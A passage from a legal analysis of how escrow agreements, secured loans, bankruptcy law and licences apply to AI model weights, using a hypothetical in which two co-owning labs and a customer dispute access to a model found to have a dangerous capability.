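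Suppliers and customers often disagree about whether a release event has happened. Under a three-party form that the American agent Iron Mountain used for years, the beneficiary sends a written request to the agent, which forwards it to the depositor. The depositor then has ten business days to state in writing that the event did not happen or that it has fixed the problem. If it does so, the agent keeps the deposit until it receives joint instructions or a court or arbitrator decides. If the depositor doesn't respond, the agent releases the deposit to the beneficiary. Another agent, Codekeeper, promises to check every claim itself before a release. An agent can check a claim against a bankruptcy filing or an end-of-support notice, but it has no particular skill in judging whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

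Receiving the deposit does not make the beneficiary its owner. The contract normally grants a licence that begins on release and limits the beneficiary to the use it had already paid for. C could run and repair the model for its own business until 2032, but could not sell access to it or publish it. These limits matter more for weights than for ordinary software because copyright may not cover the weights, in which case A's rights against C come mainly from this contract and C's promise of secrecy.

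### What a usable model deposit contains

Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* says an AI deposit needs "more careful scoping than traditional software escrow", since standard agreements rarely mention assets such as weights. C needs at least five things to run a language model the way the labs did.

| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | There is no model to run |
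| Inference code | Loads the weights and calculates answers | C must write its own, which requires knowing the model's design |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces used in training | The model produces nonsense |
| Configuration | Gives the layer sizes, number format and layout of a conversation | The model fails to load or answers badly |
| Safety filters | Check requests and answers separately from the model | The model runs, but without those checks |

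C would notice immediately if any of the first four were missing. It might not notice missing filters, since the model would seem to work and might even refuse fewer requests. The monthly check will not detect that they are missing unless the contract lists the filters as part of the deposit. Labs also update filters when users find ways around them, so a set from two years ago may give little protection.

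C could not replace a hosted service with the deposited files alone. It would also need specialised chips, the software that shares requests among them, any databases the service searches, and engineers who know how to run it all. Codekeeper sells a separate service, from $1,799 a month, that keeps a failed supplier's rented machines and connections paid for and running for an agreed period. That can work if the supplier rents from a cloud company, but if A runs the model in its own data centre, the agent cannot keep the machines on without A's help.

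Most customers of the leading labs cannot put the model in escrow, because only the owner can deposit the original weights. Codekeeper tells customers who use a model through a provider that they cannot deposit the model's weights. They can deposit their own prompts, settings and connected software, plus any modified versions they have the right to deposit, and then rebuild on another model. A lab that treats the weights as its most valuable secret has little reason to give an outside company a copy. No lab appears to have publicly announced an escrow of a frontier model's weights for a customer, so the agent's role in the case of A and B may not yet exist at that scale.

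Codekeeper's *Protecting AI with software escrow* describes a bank that insisted on escrow when it signed a contract for a fraud-detection system. The system flagged more than 2,300 suspicious transactions a day. A competitor later bought the supplier and planned to shut the system down. The story names neither company, so outsiders can't check it. The buyer was also acting for commercial reasons, and escrow contracts suit that situation well because the public has no interest in keeping a useful fraud detector from the bank that relies on it.

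### Exit plans that regulators require

Financial regulators give some customers a further reason to ask for escrow. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. A firm that relies on an outside technology service for a critical function must have a documented and tested plan for leaving that service. The contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running for an adequate transition period while the firm switches suppliers or brings the work in-house.

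Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority likewise expects banks and insurers to plan for a "stressed exit", such as one forced by a supplier's sudden failure. American bank regulators suggested in their 2023 guidance on outside suppliers that banks consider escrow when they buy software. None of these rules requires a bank to obtain a model's weights.

If C were a European bank, the transition period would be a bigger obstacle for A than the exit plan. It gives C a contractual claim that A keep running the model for a time, which is a limited form of the power to compel. A court might still refuse to order A to continue a service that endangered the public, but A would have to explain why the court should not enforce a contract written to satisfy a regulator. The labs could avoid the conflict by promising C a transition to a different model that does the same job. Such an exit plan would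 also help A resist handing over the weights, because C could not easily claim that it had no alternative.

### When A's safety decision triggers a release

Suppose C uses the model through A's servers and has no copy. A's contract with C and the agent lists "end of support" as a release event. A discovers the dangerous capability, withdraws the model and tells its customers that support has ended. C then asks the agent for the deposit.

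On the ordinary wording, C is right, because the contract releases the weights if support ends, and A has just announced that it has. Under a procedure like Iron Mountain's, A could object only by stating that support had not ended, which would be false, or that A had restored it, which would require switching the model back on. A would therefore have to choose between running a model it considers dangerous and letting C have the weights. C's copy would be the fourth, and C may never have secured a file this valuable.

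Escrow contracts normally require the beneficiary's consent before the depositor can withdraw the deposit, so A cannot simply tell the agent to delete it. If the depositor stops paying the agent's fees, the beneficiary can usually pay them instead.

A would have to ask a court to halt the release. Since nobody can undo a release, A would have a fair chance of getting a short order to keep the deposit sealed. A longer order would be harder to get, because A would need to show that it was likely to win the case even though it was asking the court to override a contract it had signed. Its best argument would be that nobody wrote "end of support" with a dangerous model in mind and that enforcing the term here would harm the public. C would reply that A could have written an exception into the contract.

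The type of danger would affect the result. If the worry is public misuse, C could offer to let only its own staff run the model, with filters, on machines cut off from the internet. But if the worry is theft, another copy adds to the risk however careful C is.

C's claim to the deposit also depends on B's conduct. If the contract treats both labs as the supplier and B keeps serving C, support has not ended, so C has no claim. No fourth copy goes to C, but C can still use the model, which A wanted to prevent.

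### A safety exception and how parties could abuse it

A can avoid this result by negotiating an exception before it deposits the weights. In plain words, and with time limits that the parties could vary, it might read:

> If A ends support because the model poses a severe danger to the public, the agent keeps the deposit sealed. A must describe the danger in writing and stop every use of the model that it controls, including its own research. Within 30 days, an evaluator whom A and C named in this agreement uses the agent's machines to test A's claim. If the evaluator confirms the danger, the deposit stays sealed, and A refunds C's unused fees and pays for C's move to another model. If the evaluator rejects the claim, or A uses the model again, the agent releases the deposit to C.

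"Severe danger" needs a definition. Barrett and colleagues quote the US standards agency's advice that deployment should "cease in a safe manner" when, for example, severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present". This is sensible guidance for a developer, but two competent evaluators could disagree about when a catastrophic risk is present. A contract could name tests and pass marks instead, but it would miss dangers that nobody foresaw at signing. The parties could combine the two approaches by listing known dangers with tests and letting the evaluator add others that are similarly serious.

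The easiest way for A to abuse its power would be to call an old model dangerous so that C buys a newer one. Requiring A to stop using the old model too is a weak deterrent if A was about to retire it anyway. Having to refund C and pay for its move makes a false claim more expensive for A. The evaluator should also run the same tests on any successor that A offers to C, because newer models are usually more capable and may well have the same dangerous ability. If A replies that the new model's filters control the danger, C can ask why A does not put those filters on the old one.

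The ban on A's own use also has a drawback for safety. A may need to run the model to learn how the dangerous capability arose, and doing so would release the weights to C under the clause. An exception for safety research under the evaluator's supervision would solve this, but A could stretch a vague exception to cover ordinary product development.

C could abuse the arrangement by treating any lapse in support as the end of support. A competitor that wanted the weights might buy a small licence, wait for A to retire one minor version and then demand the deposit. The contract should count support as continuing while A offers a reasonable replacement. C could also try to delay the evaluation, and so could A, by withholding information about how it built the model. An evaluator who depends on A for future work might side with A, so A and C should choose the evaluator together and split the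 fee.

The draft does not decide what happens if the 30 days pass without a result. Releasing the deposit would punish A for stalling, but it would also mean that slow testing alone could release the weights of a model that may be dangerous. Keeping the deposit sealed would reward A for stalling, but A can compensate C with money, while nobody can reliably recall the weights once they are released. The safer rule is to keep the deposit sealed and make A pay C an amount that rises each week. The evaluator could still order a release if A is causing the delay.

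The exception binds only A, C and the agent. If B keeps selling access to the model, a sealed deposit reduces the danger very little, so A would want B to sign as well.

A also needs matching terms in C's licence, in case C already has a copy or the agent releases one before anyone finds the danger. Those terms should require C to seal its copy when A gives notice, and to delete it if the evaluator confirms the danger. C can have an officer certify the deletion, and A can reserve the right to inspect C's machines, but neither step proves that C has no backup.

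## Lenders, trustees and the bankruptcy court

Lender L has no copy of the weights and did not help build the model, but it may be better placed than B to stop A from deleting its own copy. While A keeps up its payments, L relies on the terms of its $300 million loan. If A files for bankruptcy, A's managers can no longer dispose of valuable property on their own authority, and any of A's creditors can challenge the managers' plans in court.

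### How a lender takes weights as collateral

Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has adopted, governs loans secured on most property other than land. *Banking and Finance 2025* (Chernick, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) explains that the lender must give value, such as the loan itself, and that the borrower must have rights in the collateral. The borrower normally also signs an agreement describing the collateral. A can offer only what it owns, so L's security interest covers A's 60% share but not B's 40%.

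Weights are probably a "general intangible", which Alston & Bird's *Structured Finance Spectrum* (2025) defines as personal property that Article 9 does not classify elsewhere. The American Bar Association's *Model Intellectual Property Security Agreement* (2016) lists trade secrets, confidential data and "models" among the collateral. That wording would help L, though its drafters were probably not thinking of AI models. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* warns that weights may not fit neatly into standard descriptions, so L would do better to name the weights file, its later versions and the copies that A saved during training.

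L must also "perfect" its interest, which usually means giving public notice of it. If L fails to perfect the interest, a trustee can set it aside, and L would then rank with A's unsecured creditors. Chambers' *Private Credit 2026* (2026) explains that for general intangibles the lender must file a short form called a UCC-1 financing statement. If A is a Delaware company, L files it in Delaware. Most states now also let lenders perfect an interest in digital assets such as cryptocurrency by taking control of them. Weights are unlikely to qualify, because control means being able to exclude everyone else, and B has the same file.

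Where L must file notice of its interest can depend on whether its collateral includes registered copyrights. In *Peregrine* (1990), a lender had taken a film library as collateral and filed its notices with state offices. A federal court in California held that the lender should have recorded its interest at the US Copyright Office, so the bankrupt film company could set the interest aside. The lender in *World Auxiliary Power* (2002) had also filed only with a state, but its collateral was unregistered copyrights in manuals, drawings and software for modifying aircraft. The Ninth Circuit upheld that lender's interest because the Copyright Office has no effective way to record a claim on a work nobody has registered.

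If weights have no copyright, as Henderson and Lemley argue, the state filing is enough to protect L's claim on them. But if A registers its copyright in the code that runs the model, L's claim on that code could be weak unless L also records its interest at the Copyright Office.

### Loans that may already cover weights

Public documents rarely show whether a lender has taken weights as collateral. Kodiak, a developer of self-driving trucks, discloses a loan secured on substantially all of its assets, "including intellectual property", with some exceptions. That wording would normally cover any weights Kodiak owns, though it does not mention them.

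xAI, which develops the Grok models, took $2 billion of term loans and issued $3 billion of secured notes in June 2025, and paid a fixed 12.5% interest on most of this debt. Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* confirms that the term loans were "senior secured first-lien", meaning that those lenders came first in line for the collateral. Neither the law firm nor the note on debt in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that collateral, so it is unclear whether it included Grok's weights. The lenders may have cared more about the data centres, since the subsidiaries that guaranteed the debt included one with a data centre campus. In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported that xAI was about to repay its debt in full.

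### What the loan agreement can forbid

Kodiak's loan limits its freedom to dispose of assets and enter into certain licensing arrangements. If L's agreement has a similar clause, L can argue that deleting a file disposes of it. A could answer that "dispose" means transferring the file to someone else, or that the clause lets A discard assets it no longer needs. The *Model Intellectual Property Security Agreement* has a section on protecting the collateral, and deletion would more clearly breach a duty of that kind. L can avoid the argument by expressly forbidding deletion.

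If A deletes its copy despite such a clause, L can demand immediate repayment of the whole $300 million. If A has the cash, it can repay L first and then delete the copy without breaching the loan. If it doesn't have the cash, deleting the copy would probably bankrupt it. L could also ask a court for a temporary order blocking a planned deletion.

L has less reason to object if A withdraws or seals the model, because the file still exists. But many loans require the borrower to keep its earnings above a set level, and A could breach that term by withdrawing its main product.

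L also has some protection if the weights change hands. *Secured Transactions 201* (Gotberg, Irving and colleagues, 2026) states that a security interest generally continues in collateral after the borrower sells or licenses it. If B wrongfully erased A's copy, L's interest would extend to A's claim for damages.

### What L can do if A defaults

If A defaults, L can sell A's share of the weights, as long as the sale is commercially reasonable. With A's consent, L can instead keep the share and cancel some or all of the debt. L still has to obtain the weights file without breaking into A's servers. The bar association's model agreement includes sections on the lender's licence to use the intellectual property and its access to the borrower's "systems and expertise".

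The buyer replaces A as co-owner and has no more power over B's copy than A had. Having just paid for the model, the buyer will probably want to run it. Article 9 does not let L order A to run the model in the meantime.

A may have promised B that it would never pledge its share. Article 9 can make such a promise partly unenforceable, as the model agreement notes. L might then hold a valid security interest in A's share and collect from a later sale, but B could still refuse to accept L as a co-owner.

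### What happens when A files for bankruptcy

Suppose A cannot repay L and files under Chapter 11. Under section 541 of the Bankruptcy Code, A's 60% share and its copy of the file go into the estate, and B's 40% stays outside. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, stresses that bankruptcy does not enlarge the debtor's rights and treats joint ventures with unclear ownership as a particular complication. If a contract required A to get B's consent to run the model, A could not escape that requirement just by filing.

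Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) finds "virtually no" bankruptcy cases that address AI assets, so judges have little to guide them. The best-known AI bankruptcy, of the app-building company Builder.ai, was mostly about alleged fraud. Baker Donelson adds that a failing company may have cut its security staff, which could make it hard to prove that its weights are still a trade secret.

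The result is different if a company owns the weights and A owns 60% of the company. A's estate then contains the shares, and the weights stay with the company, which has not filed for bankruptcy. Its board can still withdraw or delete the model without asking the bankruptcy court, but the trustee could use A's votes to replace the directors.

The automatic stay under section 362 halts debt collection. It also bars outsiders from taking control of estate property, so L cannot sell A's share without the court's permission. L can get that permission if its collateral is losing value and A cannot compensate L for the loss. Baker Donelson notes that AI models lose value quickly as newer ones appear, which would help L's case.

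The stay prevents B from deleting A's copy. B can probably keep running its own copy, because the estate has no more right to stop B than A had. The escrow agent can probably keep its copy too, at least for a time. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a city did not breach the ban on taking control of estate property merely by keeping cars it had impounded before their owners filed for bankruptcy.

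Because A is now a debtor in possession, its managers must act for the creditors as a trustee would. The court can replace them with an independent trustee for reasons such as fraud, dishonesty or gross mismanagement. Creditors would very likely request one if the managers announced that they would soon delete the company's most valuable asset. In Chapter 7, a trustee takes over from the start. If A is a public benefit corporation, its directors could weigh the public's interests before the filing, but the law is unsettled on how far they may do so while running an estate for creditors.

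### Which kinds of shutdown need a judge's approval

Section 363 restrains A's own managers, although the stay does not. They can use estate property in the ordinary course of business without asking anyone. Under section 363(b), they must notify creditors and give them a chance to be heard before using, selling or leasing it in any other way. Courts generally decide what is ordinary by asking whether similar companies routinely do the same thing and whether this company's creditors would have expected it.

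| What A wants to do | Does it need approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a model that loses money | Probably not | AI companies often retire models, and the file survives |
| Withdraw its main product | Probably | Creditors were relying on the revenue |
| Seal a model that nobody is using | Probably not | The estate can still sell it |
| Delete an outdated version | Probably not, if it is worthless | Companies routinely clear out old files |
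| Delete its only copy of a valuable model | Almost certainly | Creditors would have little left to sell |

A could argue that section 363(b) does not cover deletion, because deleting a file is not using, selling or leasing it. A judge is unlikely to accept that managers who need permission to sell something may destroy it without permission.

To get approval, the managers need a good business reason. They could present evidence that nobody would buy the model, or that it exposes the estate to large lawsuits. The danger to the public would matter too, but L would reply that sealing the weights removes most of that danger and preserves the collateral. Judges can hear urgent requests within days, so A's best course is to seal the weights at once and then ask for permission to delete them.

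If A's directors delete the model shortly before filing for bankruptcy, they avoid the hearing, but the trustee may sue them. The trustee inherits A's claims against its directors, including a claim that they destroyed A's main asset while A was insolvent. Directors who had studied the evidence and recorded their reasons would have a reasonable defence. If the trustee won, it could recover money from them but not the model.

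### Whether creditors can force the estate to run a model

Bankruptcy law might seem to oblige a failed lab to keep a dangerous model running. The argument goes like this:

1. The weights belong to the estate.
2. Whoever runs the estate must get as much value from it as possible for the creditors.
3. The weights are worth more in use than in storage.
4. Creditors can therefore make the estate run the model.

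The premise about ownership is correct, at least for A's share. Managers do have a duty to get value from the estate, but they can choose among reasonable ways of doing so. In *Lionel* (1983), a bankrupt toy-train company wanted to sell its stake in a profitable electronics business, mainly because its creditors' committee insisted. A federal appeals court blocked the sale because the creditors' insistence was not a good enough business reason.

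A model is often worth no more in use than switched off. A may be bankrupt because the model costs more to serve than it earns. Running a dangerous model can also create new debts that the estate must pay before its old ones. In *Reading v. Brown* (1968), a fire started in a building that a court-appointed receiver was managing for a bankrupt company, and it spread to the neighbours' property. The Supreme Court held that people harmed by the receiver's negligence should collect ahead of the ordinary creditors. If an estate negligently ran a model that helped someone build a weapon, the victims could make the same claim. A well-advised creditor might therefore prefer the model switched off until someone buys it.

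The Bankruptcy Code gives creditors no general power to order the estate to run a product, so the conclusion would not follow even if all three premises were true. Creditors can oppose a deletion, ask for a trustee, or propose their own plan for the company once its exclusive right to propose one has ended. That right lasts 120 days, and the court can extend it to 18 months. Creditors who use these powers are more likely to bring about a sale to a company that will run the model.

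Lenders also have influence because A needs money during the case. A cannot spend cash that is part of L's collateral unless L consents or the court allows it. A new lender can insist on conditions, such as a deadline for selling the model. Chafetz and colleagues point out that these loans are often secured by substantially all of a company's assets, and that doubts about who owns the AI assets can make the loans hard to get. If A withdraws its main product, it may be unable to finance its reorganisation.

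Creditors have an even weaker claim to continued operation in Chapter 7. Section 721 lets the court authorise the trustee to run the business for a limited period if that serves the estate's interest and is consistent with an orderly liquidation. Without that authorisation the business stops, so a model in Chapter 7 is likely to go offline while the trustee stores the weights and looks for a buyer. The trustee might keep it running for a few weeks so that the buyer gets A's customers as well as the weights.

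### Selling B's share along with A's

A's 60% share may sell badly on its own, because the buyer would be paying for a model that B can also run and perhaps license. Section 363(h) lets the trustee sell the whole model, including B's share, even if B objects. The trustee must show that:

- it is impracticable to divide the property between the estate and B;
- A's share alone would fetch significantly less than A's part of the price for the whole;
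- the benefit to the estate outweighs the harm to B.

The section also excludes property used to produce or supply electricity or gas for sale, which has no bearing on weights.

Suppose a buyer would pay $100 million for the whole model but only $25 million for A's share. Under section 363(j), the trustee pays B its 40% of the proceeds after deducting the costs of the sale. Section 363(i) lets B buy the model itself at the price the outsider has agreed to pay. Ignoring costs, the possible results are:

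| Sale | A's estate receives | Result for B | Who owns the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's share alone, for $25 million | $25 million | Keeps its share and its copy | The buyer and B |
| The whole model, to an outsider | $60 million | Receives $40 million | The buyer |
| The whole model, to B at the same price | $60 million | Pays $100 million and gets $40 million back | B |

If the sale cost $5 million to arrange, the estate would receive $57 million and B $38 million. The trustee's fee does not come out of B's share.

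Selling the whole model would bring the estate $35 million more than selling A's share alone. B would argue that its own loss would be greater than that. If B's products depend on the model, $40 million may be poor compensation for a business that can no longer operate.

B can also point to L's loan. A owes L $300 million, and L has first claim on the estate's $60 million. If L takes all of it, A's other creditors gain nothing, and a judge may see no benefit to the estate that could justify the harm to B. The trustee would probably have to persuade L to leave part of the price, perhaps $5 million, for those creditors.

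Section 363(h) is also limited to certain forms of co-ownership, such as tenancy in common, in which each owner has an undivided share. American courts often describe co-owners of patents and copyrights as tenants in common, but it is less clear whether two companies that share a trade secret qualify.

A's bankruptcy could give B sole ownership of the model that A wanted to delete. If B went bankrupt instead, A could match the outsider's $100 million bid, get $60 million back, and own the whole model for a net cost of $40 million. A could then delete the weights, but only if the court had also ordered B to hand over or erase its copy and A's own loan allowed the deletion.

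### Whether two copies count as a division

B can oppose a trustee's sale of the whole model by arguing that the model can be divided. The trustee must show that division is impracticable, but A and B each already have a complete copy. The court could declare each lab the sole owner of its own copy, with no duties to the other, and order one lab to pay the other if the split did not reflect their 60–40 shares. Courts sometimes order such payments when they cannot divide land exactly. On this view, section 363(h) does not apply, and the trustee can sell only what A has.

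The trustee would reply that dividing property gives each owner something the other no longer has. When a court divides a farm, each owner can fence off a part and keep the other out. Two labs with the same weights would compete to sell the same model, and either could license or publish it. If competition reduced the value of each copy to $30 million, the labs would together have $60 million instead of the $100 million that a single owner would pay.

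The trustee has the better argument if the labs mainly co-own a secret, because a secret is worth less when two independent companies are free to exploit it. But if B's contract with A already lets each lab use and license the model as it likes, B has the better argument, because giving each lab its own copy would change little and would be hard to describe as destroying an exclusive right. No court appears to have decided the question for weights.

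A division would address A's safety concerns less well than a sale to a cautious buyer, because after a division A might not have even a contractual right to object to what B does with the model.

### When public safety limits the creditors' rights

Under section 554, the trustee can also abandon property that is burdensome to the estate or of little value to it. Abandonment does not destroy the property, which normally goes back to the debtor. If A has gone into Chapter 7 and dismissed its staff, there may be nobody left to look after the weights. The cloud provider might delete them when the bills go unpaid, or someone might steal them first.

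The Supreme Court limited a trustee's power to abandon property in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986). A waste-oil company had gone bankrupt, leaving toxic oil in leaking containers. The trustee wanted to abandon the company's New York site, which would have ended the security measures that kept out vandals and reduced the risk of fire. By five votes to four, the Court held that a trustee may not abandon property in violation of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from "identified hazards". It added that a speculative future danger is not enough to prevent abandonment.

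A trustee who stops paying to guard dangerous weights is in much the same position. But *Midlantic* applies only if abandoning the weights would break a specific law. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to follow a published framework that covers how they secure unreleased weights. If A is one of them, the state could argue that the trustee must keep the file secure. The trustee would answer that the statute covers risk management in general and does not identify a hazard in this file. Test results showing that the model could help someone build a biological weapon would make the state's argument much stronger. Even then, the trustee could comply by storing the file safely and would not have to delete it.

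Another federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 959(b), requires trustees and debtors in possession to follow valid state law when they manage property, as its owner would have to. If a state prohibited running a model with a certain capability, creditors could not demand that the estate run it. A's voluntary safety policy does not have the same force because it is not a law.

Under section 362(b)(4), government bodies can continue to enforce public health and safety laws despite the automatic stay, although they generally cannot collect money judgments this way. In *Penn Terra* (1984), a federal appeals court let Pennsylvania enforce an order requiring a bankrupt coal-mining company to repair environmental damage, even though the repairs would use money that creditors wanted. A state attorney general could ask a court to stop A from running a dangerous model during the bankruptcy, but would still need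 a law that authorised the request, since the exemption only removes the stay. B and members of the public cannot use the exemption.

### Canada and England

Canadian law can put a public duty further ahead of lenders. In *Redwater* (2019), an Alberta oil company had gone bankrupt owing its main lender about C$5 million. The trustee wanted to keep the productive wells and walk away from the exhausted ones, leaving others to pay for sealing them. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the provincial regulator was enforcing a public duty, not claiming a debt. The estate therefore had to use its assets to deal with the old wells before paying creditors, including the secured lender.

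Sealing an oil well is expensive, but deleting weights or storing them offline costs almost nothing, so L would lose far more from being unable to sell the model than from paying to make it safe. A Canadian regulator would still need a law that imposed the duty, but if one required A to delete the weights, *Redwater* suggests that L could not insist on a sale first.

In England, A would probably go into administration. An administrator, who must be a licensed insolvency practitioner, takes control from the directors, and a moratorium stops most creditors from enforcing their claims. The administrator tries to rescue the company or, failing that, to get creditors a better result than an immediate liquidation would. A lender whose security covers substantially all of a company's property can usually choose the administrator without a court hearing. L could therefore help decide who controls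 A's copy, which an American lender cannot do directly.

An English administrator has more freedom than an American debtor in possession, and can usually sell the company's assets without a judge's approval. But creditors can complain to the court that the administrator unfairly harmed their interests by deleting a valuable model, so a careful administrator would ask the court for directions first.

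If A went into liquidation, the liquidator could disclaim "onerous property", which is property that is hard to sell or could bring further liabilities. In *Celtic Extraction* (1999), the Court of Appeal let liquidators disclaim waste-management licences even though this freed the companies from the licences' environmental duties. An English liquidator may therefore be able to disclaim dangerous property that an American trustee could not abandon under *Midlantic*. Disclaiming A's share would end A's rights in the weights, but the file would stay wherever it was stored. B could then ask the court to transfer the disclaimed share to it, and would become the sole owner if the court agreed.

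## What bankruptcy does to licences and to promises to shut down

A's bankruptcy estate includes its contracts as well as its share of the weights. Among them are the licence that lets C run the model until 2032 and perhaps an agreement in which the labs promised each other to seal the model if either found it dangerous. Bankruptcy law may let A stop performing both. C can probably keep running its copy anyway, but a lab that relied on the other's promise to seal the model may have only a claim for money.

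### Keeping, transferring or rejecting a contract

Section 365 of the U.S. Code's *Title 11—Bankruptcy* governs executory contracts, which are contracts that neither side has finished performing. The trustee or A's management can assume (keep) such a contract with the court's approval. A must then remedy most past breaches, compensate the other side for its losses and show that it can perform in future. A can then usually assign the contract to someone else, even if the contract forbids it.

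A can instead reject the contract. The law treats rejection as a breach that happened just before A filed for bankruptcy, so the other side's claim for damages ranks with A's unsecured debts from before the filing. A cannot keep the parts it likes and reject the rest. In Chapter 7, a contract that the trustee has not assumed within 60 days counts as rejected, unless the court allows more time. In Chapter 11, A can usually wait until the court confirms its reorganisation plan, but B or C can ask the judge to set an earlier deadline.

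B and C cannot avoid this with a clause that ends their contracts if A goes bankrupt, because section 365(e) makes most such clauses unenforceable during the case.

### From Lubrizol to Tempnology

In 1982, Richmond Metal Finishers licensed a metal-coating process to Lubrizol, a chemicals company. Richmond filed for bankruptcy the next year and asked to reject the licence, because the process was its main asset and would be easier to sell if Lubrizol had no rights to it. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed the rejection in *Lubrizol v. Richmond Metal Finishers* (1985; reprinted in the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Judicial Panel*, 2018). The court held that Lubrizol could claim damages but could no longer use the process, since continued use would defeat the purpose of rejection. The judges accepted that their ruling might discourage companies from dealing with businesses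 in financial trouble, but thought Congress had left them no choice.

A Senate report warned that the *Lubrizol* ruling threatened "an end to the system of licensing", as Skadden (2010) recounts. The U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-506* (1988) added section 365(n) to the Code. If a bankrupt owner of intellectual property rejects a licence, the licensee may now treat the contract as over or keep its rights for the rest of the term. But the Code's definition of intellectual property left out trademarks, so courts still had to decide whether *Lubrizol* applied to them.

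Easterbrook (2012), writing for the Seventh Circuit in *Sunbeam Products, Inc. v. Chicago American Manufacturing, LLC*, held that rejecting a trademark licence in bankruptcy does not end the licensee's right to use the mark. Lakewood, a struggling maker of box fans, had hired Chicago American Manufacturing to build them. The manufacturer was reluctant to invest without assured payment, so Lakewood agreed to let it sell any 2009 fans Lakewood did not buy, under Lakewood's brand. Lakewood's trustee later rejected the contract and sold the business to Sunbeam, which sued to stop the fan sales. The bankruptcy judge had sided with the manufacturer out of fairness. Easterbrook found no such discretion in the Bankruptcy Code but reached the same result from its text. The Code treats rejection as a breach, and outside bankruptcy an owner cannot cancel a licence by breaking its own promises.

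In *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company can keep using trademarks it has licensed after the bankrupt owner rejects the licence. Tempnology had licensed its clothing trademarks to Mission, a distributor, and rejected the licence in bankruptcy. A bankruptcy court held that Mission had lost the right to use the trademarks, but the Supreme Court disagreed and compared the licence to a photocopier lease. If the dealer stops servicing the copier, the customer can keep using it and sue for damages, and the dealer cannot take it back. The same is true if the dealer is bankrupt, except that the customer may recover only a small fraction of its damages.

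C's copy of the weights is like the photocopier. A can stop servicing it but cannot cancel C's right to use it.

### Insolvency abroad

A foreign insolvency could threaten an American licensee in the same way. Qimonda, a German chipmaker, became insolvent in 2009 with about 10,000 patents, some 4,000 of them American, according to the South Carolina Law Review's *Jaffe v. Samsung Electronics Co*. Qimonda and its competitors, including Samsung, IBM and Intel, had licensed patents to one another. German law allowed Qimonda's administrator, Michael Jaffé, to stop honouring those licences. He wanted to license the patents again for money, so he asked an American court to apply German law to the American ones.

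The Fourth Circuit, which had also decided *Lubrizol*, upheld a ruling in *Dr. Michael Jaffe v. Samsung Electronics Company* that the licensees kept their rights under section 365(n) (Niemeyer, 2013). Cleary Gottlieb's *Fourth Circuit Protects Patent Licensees from Termination of Licenses* (2013) explains that American courts may help a foreign administrator only if they sufficiently protect creditors' interests. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Glass Half Full for U.S. Creditors in Jaffe v. Samsung Electronics Co*, the court also feared that other owners might move their patents to German companies set up just to reject licences. ArentFox Schiff reports that the Supreme Court declined to review the case.

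If A were German, C could use this ruling to defend its right to run the model in the United States. The ruling would help C much less with a copy on a server in Frankfurt, because it concerned American patents.

### What C keeps if A rejects its licence

Section 365(n) preserves C's rights as they stood when A filed for bankruptcy.

| What C wants | Can C insist on it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To keep running its own copy | Yes, until 2032 | The licence lasts for its agreed term |
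| A copy it does not yet have | Only if the licence or a linked agreement promises one | The trustee must hand over what those agreements provide |
| To stay the only licensee | Yes, if the licence is exclusive | The statute specifically preserves exclusivity |
| A's servers | No | The estate can stop providing services |
| Updates and safety repairs | No | C cannot make A perform, and gets no rights in A's later work |

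FindLaw's *Bankruptcy Code Section 365(n) Protects Licensees Right to Continued Use* emphasises the limit on later work. C could therefore be left with the same version and its ageing safeguards until 2032. C's engineers could write new filters but might lack the training records A would use to repair the model itself.

C would still have to pay A in full. *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (Contreras 2022) reprints part of *Prize Frize* (1994), in which a company had licensed the technology for a French-fry vending machine for $1.25 million plus royalties. The company stopped its $50,000 monthly payments, saying that the machine had a design defect. The Ninth Circuit held that to keep the licence, the company had to pay the fee without deducting damages. The court did not decide whether part of a fee might be payment for the owner's other duties, because the company had raised that point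 too late. C would do well to agree separate prices for the weights and their maintenance, so that it can argue for paying only for the weights if maintenance stops.

Until A decides whether to reject the licence, C can demand in writing that A either perform it or hand over the material the licence promises. C does not breach the automatic stay by using the copy it already has. In *Inslaw* (1991), another case in Contreras's chapter, the US Justice Department kept using a bankrupt supplier's case-tracking software and installed it in 23 more offices. A federal appeals court held that this was not an attempt to control the estate's property, although the supplier could still sue over any breach of contract.

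The same rules protect an escrow deposit. The estate must not interfere with C's right to obtain the weights "from another entity", including under an agreement "supplementary" to the licence. The escrow agreement should therefore refer to the licence expressly. A release clause triggered by A rejecting the licence or ending support is also safer than a clause triggered by the bankruptcy filing itself, which A could argue is unenforceable under section 365(e).

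### Whether weights are intellectual property under the Code

C gets these statutory rights only if the weights fit the definition of intellectual property in section 101(35A). It includes trade secrets, patented inventions and works protected by copyright, but only "to the extent protected by applicable nonbankruptcy law". If Henderson and Lemley are right that weights have no copyright, C must rely on trade secrecy. Baker Donelson thinks a licence to weights that are trade secrets likely qualifies, but a contract for access to a service may not.

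C may thus have to prove that A guarded the file carefully, while A's creditors would rather sell the weights without C's licence. Many licences state that what they license is intellectual property under the Code. Such a clause can stop A from arguing otherwise, but it cannot make a leaked file secret again. The code that runs the model qualifies separately as intellectual property if copyright protects it.

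If the weights fall outside the definition, under *Tempnology* C can still use the copy it has. C might even be better off in one respect, because section 365(n) forbids a licensee to deduct its damages from royalties and the general rule does not, as Justice Sotomayor pointed out in a concurring opinion. But the general rule does not make the estate hand anything over, so C would be worse off if neither it nor an escrow agent had a copy.

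A customer who only sends requests to A's servers has neither protection in practice, because it has no copy to keep using.

### When C goes bankrupt

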